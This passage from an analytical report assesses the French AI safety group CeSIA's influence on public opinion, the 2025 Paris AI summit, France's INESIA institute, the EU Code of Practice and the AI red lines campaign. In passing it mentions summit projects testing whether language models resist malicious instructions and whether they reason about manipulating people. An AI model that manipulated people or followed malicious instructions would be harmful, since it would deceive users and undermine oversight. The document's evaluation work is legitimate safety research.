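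CeSIA told donors that its own work might polarise the debate. It saw "sparks" in France of the international quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety, and hoped to calm it by inviting experts from different fields to the same panels and round tables. It has not reported whether these changed anyone's mind. An earlier plan for cooperation was rather one-sided. Dana and colleagues wanted to meet academic researchers so that the academics could learn about AI safety and, if they wished, adapt their research towards it, but did not suggest that safety researchers might change their agendas in return.

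### Did French opinion change?

The French were wary of AI before this outreach began. In an Ipsos survey from May and June 2023, which the commission cited, 68% of French respondents thought AI development should be paused. The figure was higher in China (79%) and the United States (74%), so the French result doesn't need an explanation specific to France. *L’intelligence artificielle dans le monde du travail* (Lévy, Reich and Ollivier, 2023), also from that June, described the French as divided but mostly hostile to AI at work.

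CeSIA later commissioned a survey from the polling company OpinionWay and published the results in spring 2026 in *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*. 8% of respondents wanted to speed up AI development in France and Europe, and 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it for a time. Three quarters feared losing control of some AI systems, and 78% worried that AI could help someone design chemical or biological weapons.

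These answers show that the concerns CeSIA promotes are now widespread, but not that CeSIA spread them. There is no earlier OpinionWay result to compare them with. The Ipsos question is not comparable, because OpinionWay's respondents could choose between several speeds, so the difference between 68% support for a pause in the Ipsos poll and at most 42% in OpinionWay's is not evidence that support fell. CeSIA also chose the headline, and could as accurately have written that fewer than half of the French want to slow AI down sharply.

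By 2026, cybercrime and elections had also become reasons to worry about AI. CeSIA's newsletter issue *Téléphone rouge* credits Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with making AI-enabled cybercrime suddenly famous worldwide. Ifop's *Presidentielle 2027* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults that July, found mainly fear and distrust about the use of AI in the coming presidential campaign, a concern that has little to do with losing control of advanced systems.

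A better series of surveys would probably not show whether CeSIA's early outreach changed public opinion. The pollster Cluster17 questioned the French about AI for the magazine Le Point before and after that outreach, surveying 2,242 people for *Regard des Français sur le développement de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023) and 1,543 for *Le regard des Français sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025). With samples of this size, a change of less than about three percentage points could easily be due to chance. If all three million views of the video had come from different French adults (5% or 6% of the total), and it had changed the mind of one viewer in five, national opinion would have moved by about one point.

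No known media study shows that EffiSciences or CeSIA changed French coverage of AI risk or public attitudes toward it. They may still have influenced journalists or people who watched the video without this showing up in national surveys.

The surveys raise a more awkward problem for CeSIA's strategy, which assumed that public concern would eventually influence policymakers. In 2023, most French people wanted a pause, yet President Macron told the Paris summit in February 2025 that France would "accelerate". CeSIA wrote in 2026 that there was a considerable gap between what citizens wanted and what politicians were doing.

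## The 2025 Paris summit and French AI policy

CeSIA, rather than EffiSciences, did the policy work around the AI Action Summit, despite the 2023 plan to leave governance to others. EffiSciences supplied most of CeSIA's team and some of the credibility it needed, since staff could introduce themselves as teachers at ENS and already knew Stuart Russell. The two organisations had not fully separated by the summit. *Registation*, CeSIA's online sign-up form for an event on 11 February 2025, came from an EffiSciences account.

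The team was trying to influence a government that had already chosen its approach to AI. By July 2024, when CeSIA was a few months old, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) was describing France as resistant to the American and British focus on the risks of the most advanced systems. France had signed the declaration at Bletchley Park, but had also almost caused the EU's AI Act to fail by trying to weaken the rules for powerful models.

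### Preparing for the summit

CeSIA's main effort was the Turing Dialogues, a series of round tables on the future challenges of AI. CeSIA names the OECD, Mistral, Mozilla and Mila, the Montreal research institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, among the participants. France's data protection authority (CNIL), cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) and national metrology and testing laboratory (LNE) also took part. CeSIA says it also presented AI risks at the headquarters of many of these organisations. This was very good access for an eight-employee group less than a year old.

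It is much harder to tell whether the meetings changed anyone's position. Mistral took part, but its chief executive was still dismissing his rivals' warnings a year after the summit.

CeSIA also co-organised a symposium in Paris before the summit, with talks by Bengio, Russell and Dan Nechita, who had helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament. CeSIA reported that everyone on the panel was interested in red lines. This agreement is less notable because Bengio had already supported CeSIA's op-ed on the subject.

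For the summit's official consultation, The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, gathered the views of more than 200 experts, and its partners consulted over 10,000 citizens. CeSIA says the final report cited its submission 11 times, which is the closest any claim comes to measuring influence. Segerie repeats the number in his CV, but neither he nor CeSIA explains what the report cited. The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite*, a short summary of the results, names no individual contributors, so it is not evidence for or against the count.

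The summary includes some of CeSIA's concerns. The consultation called for international scientific cooperation on AI risks, a report card on companies' commitments, and clear thresholds for oversight. CeSIA had been working with the OECD on risk thresholds, so it may have helped get them included, but CFG, a Brussels think tank, was also pressing the summit to adopt them. Different people wrote the consultation report and the summit's declaration. Eleven citations would be evidence that The Future Society, which later became CeSIA's partner in the red lines campaign, found the submission useful, but not that the French government did.

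Segerie also writes that CeSIA hosted an official side event with the UN, METR (which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities) and GovAI (a British research centre on AI governance). The sign-up form describes a one-hour meeting at Sorbonne University on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, and how they could help countries agree on the main risks. It lists only CeSIA and the university as organisers, so the others may have sent speakers, or Segerie may mean a different event. Either way, the event was one of many. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* put the number planned for 11 February, the day the heads of state met, at about a hundred.

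Several larger organisations would have argued for safety in Paris without CeSIA. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit, had a member of staff leading its work on the summit and published recommendations in French, some of them addressed to the hosts. CeSIA added a group based in Paris that knew the French agencies and could invite them to a university. It also joined the international discussion of what the summits were for. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues) lists Charles Martinet, later CeSIA's head of public affairs, as the second of its 30 authors and gives his affiliations as Oxford and CeSIA. The paper is one of the few pieces of evidence for CeSIA's standing that do not come from CeSIA.

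### What the summit produced

Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, had co-chaired the French AI commission. Five days before the leaders' meetings began, she defended the summit's broad agenda before the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), she wanted to make AI more concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education. She also had a "clear" economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. She argued that the more people understood and tried AI, the more they would see it as a practical tool with advantages and drawbacks rather than as science fiction.

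The summit followed this plan. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure. About 60 countries and organisations signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign.

In one of the harshest verdicts on the summit, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet called it "a setback for global AI risk management". Their commentary, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, was published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies had promised to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, but Campos and Touzet wrote that the French programme had excluded any follow-up. They said it had also sidelined the 100 scientists behind the International AI Safety Report, and that banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Campos co-founded EffiSciences and advises CeSIA, so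 the commentary is close to the team's own view of the summit it had tried to influence.

Other observers mostly agreed, however. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who says the summit disappointed him, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Companies presented their safety frameworks at meetings that participants had hastily organised in hotels around Paris. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025), written for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, is more detached. It calls Macron's wider ambitions "commendable" but finds no substantial commitments to AI safety in the declaration.

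The claim that there was no follow-up may be slightly too strong. *Voluntary AI Commitments at the Paris AI Action Summit* (interface, 2025) describes a panel on 10 February about progress on the Seoul commitments, with a Japanese vice-minister and a research executive from the AI company Cohere. It is unclear whether the panel was on the official programme.

Tasioulas, Cofone and Green praised the declaration for moving away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats, although they criticised the summit in their title, *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*. A later report on Vie publique, a French government information site, refers to the summit's "success" and says it confirmed France's leading role internationally.

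Some people who worried about present harms were still dissatisfied with the broader agenda. *Devoid of any meaning* (Davies, 2025) quotes David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, who thought the declaration did not adequately address real-world risks and harms. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique liked the environmental pledge but complained that, on fundamental rights, the signatories "just committed to talking more".

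A month before the summit, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues at GovAI, set out three tests for it: securing the future of the summit series, bringing in senior American and Chinese representatives, and showing progress on safety commitments. France did reasonably well on the first two, since India agreed to host the next summit and the United States and China both took part. It largely failed the third, which mattered most to CeSIA.

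CeSIA's preparation had no visible effect on the summit's direction, though that does not mean the work was bad. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that the United States had insisted that the declaration not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. A small French non-profit could hardly have overcome that demand, even with the hosts' support.

Technical safety work had a small part in the official programme. The French government's *France 2030* (2025) lists 35 AI projects chosen for the summit from over 100 applications. One, by the company PRISM Eval, tested how well 25 language models resisted malicious instructions. In another, Apollo Research built six tests of whether advanced models reason about manipulating people. Neither CeSIA nor EffiSciences is on the list, although CeSIA did similar work with its BELLS benchmark. ANSSI also presented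 months of work on AI and cybersecurity in the summit's strand on trustworthy AI, according to its *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025).

### INESIA

France's new evaluation institute is a better test of CeSIA's influence, because CeSIA said beforehand that it was advising the government on such a body. CeSIA also said it had close links with LNE, which it expected to set up the institute.

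The government launched INESIA on 31 January 2025, days before the summit. Its four members are ANSSI, LNE, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, the state's centre of expertise on digital regulation. Its missions are to evaluate the reliability and performance of AI models, secure advanced models, and support regulation (LNE, 2025). Two government departments, the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the Directorate General for Enterprise, lead it. CeSIA was right that LNE would take part but wrong about who would be in charge, or the plan changed. This suggests that CeSIA knew one of the members well but was not close to the final decision.

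Neither LNE nor Campus France mentions CeSIA in its account of INESIA's launch. This is weak evidence against CeSIA's influence, because governments rarely credit the groups that advise them. The other likely reasons for creating the institute are stronger evidence. Campus France presents INESIA as in line with the Seoul Declaration of May 2024. Torchio writes that ten countries and the EU promised at Seoul to create safety institutes, and lists France among those that have since done so. CeSIA was only just starting work at the time, and the French AI commission had already asked for the ability to evaluate the most advanced systems. Before the Paris summit, the prominent French think tank Institut Montaigne called for a national AI authority in *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*. France would also have looked odd hosting the summit without an institute when Britain, the United States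 and Japan had one.

INESIA would almost certainly exist without CeSIA. CeSIA may still have influenced INESIA's mandate, and the mission to secure advanced models is the one closest to CeSIA's concerns. However, CeSIA has not identified any part of INESIA's design that came from its advice.

INESIA is also a modest body. The government created it without a new legal structure, so it coordinates the work of its members, which already had much of the expertise. LNE alone had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over about 15 years.

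LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme, part of the state investment plan France 2030, to evaluate the security and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. Inria is a member of INESIA, but the notice does not connect the programme to INESIA or mention CeSIA.

### The European Code of Practice

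CeSIA has a stronger claim to influence in Brussels. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Segerie says that CeSIA contributed to all three rounds of drafting and that the final draft included some of its recommendations "verbatim". CeSIA has not said which passages it means, and the claim would be easy to check if it published its submissions next to the final text. Several organisations may also have proposed the same wording.

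The Code did not fully achieve at least one of CeSIA's aims, which is to have common thresholds for acceptable systemic risk. According to CeSIA, Measure 4.1 requires companies to define their own criteria for deciding when a systemic risk is acceptable. CeSIA wants common thresholds because the leading developers use different ones. For AI that speeds up AI research, for example, it says OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold acceleration and Anthropic's is twofold.

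Segerie also lists himself as an official evaluator for the EU AI Office from 2026 to 2028, working on the risk of harmful manipulation. If this is accurate, it is better evidence than the drafting work, because a public authority chose the team for a specific job. One of CeSIA's partners in the consortium is Apart Research, which ran student hackathons with EffiSciences. Those hackathons may have helped CeSIA win European evaluation work, although Apart Research works with many groups and could have met CeSIA in other ways.

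### The red lines campaign

After the Paris summit, CeSIA put much of its effort into the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which it launched in September 2025 with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Over 90 organisations and more than 200 people signed, including 12 Nobel laureates and 10 former heads of state or government. The Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa presented the call at the UN General Assembly, and Bengio spoke about it at the Security Council. CeSIA counted more than 300 media mentions.

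The call is easily the most prominent thing the former EffiSciences team has done. The signatures and speeches are public, so the claim depends less on CeSIA's word than most of its other claims do. Credit is harder to divide because CeSIA says it initiated and co-led the call, but Bengio, Russell and The Future Society had far better international contacts, and many signatories probably responded to them. Signing also takes little effort. CeSIA itself warned that the call would "deprecate quickly if not activated soon", and in late 2025 it published a plan for turning it into policy.

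In the technical half of the plan, CeSIA wanted the leading AI companies to agree on common risk thresholds, which regulators could then adopt. It had held a pilot workshop in October 2024 with ten participants, including staff from AI companies, and reported a consensus that harmonisation was needed. In March 2026 it held another in London with FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, where representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers compared their thresholds. Segerie reports that they discussed harmonisation, but does not report any agreement on a threshold.

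The diplomatic half had firmer targets. CeSIA first needed a government to champion red lines, and considered France ideal because it held the G7 presidency in 2026 and has a permanent seat on the Security Council. CeSIA wanted the G7 to commit in June to building the capacity for a coordinated slowdown of AI development, for use if a system crossed a red line or there was an extreme warning sign. It then wanted the General Assembly to pass a resolution on red lines in September. Such resolutions do not bind governments, so CeSIA's highest hope for the year was a resolution that would start negotiations.

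The campaign's first big occasion in 2026 was the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February, which delegations from more than 80 countries attended. Segerie writes that CeSIA held a workshop there on unacceptable risks with officials from the EU, Japan, Singapore, Brazil, Denmark, Canada and UNESCO. His list does not include France, the United States, China or India. CeSIA was unimpressed by the summit as a whole. The final declaration had seven pillars, called "chakras", and CeSIA titled its newsletter on the summit *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI").

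The G7 was a difficult target too. Kraus (2025) pointed out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the group's 2025 statement on AI never used the word "safety". A year later, CeSIA was asking the same governments to prepare to slow AI development. Before the June summit, it also worked with the Paris Peace Forum on a less contentious subject. Their *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research* asked researchers for their views by 19 May 2026 and opened with the growing ability of AI systems to carry out cyberattacks.

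The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where CeSIA had hoped to put red lines on the agenda. Five civil society coalitions published their conclusions in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which argues for inclusive and rights-based governance. This is a much broader programme than a ban on a few dangerous capabilities.

There is no confirmation that the G7 made the statement CeSIA wanted or that the General Assembly passed a resolution on red lines. CeSIA's plan ranked seven levels of success, from learning something useful to a UN resolution that opens negotiations. The campaign has probably reached the second level, greater awareness among senior policymakers. The workshops may have brought it closer to the third, an accepted norm that countries should coordinate their risk thresholds, but CeSIA has yet to show that any government has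 taken up the cause.
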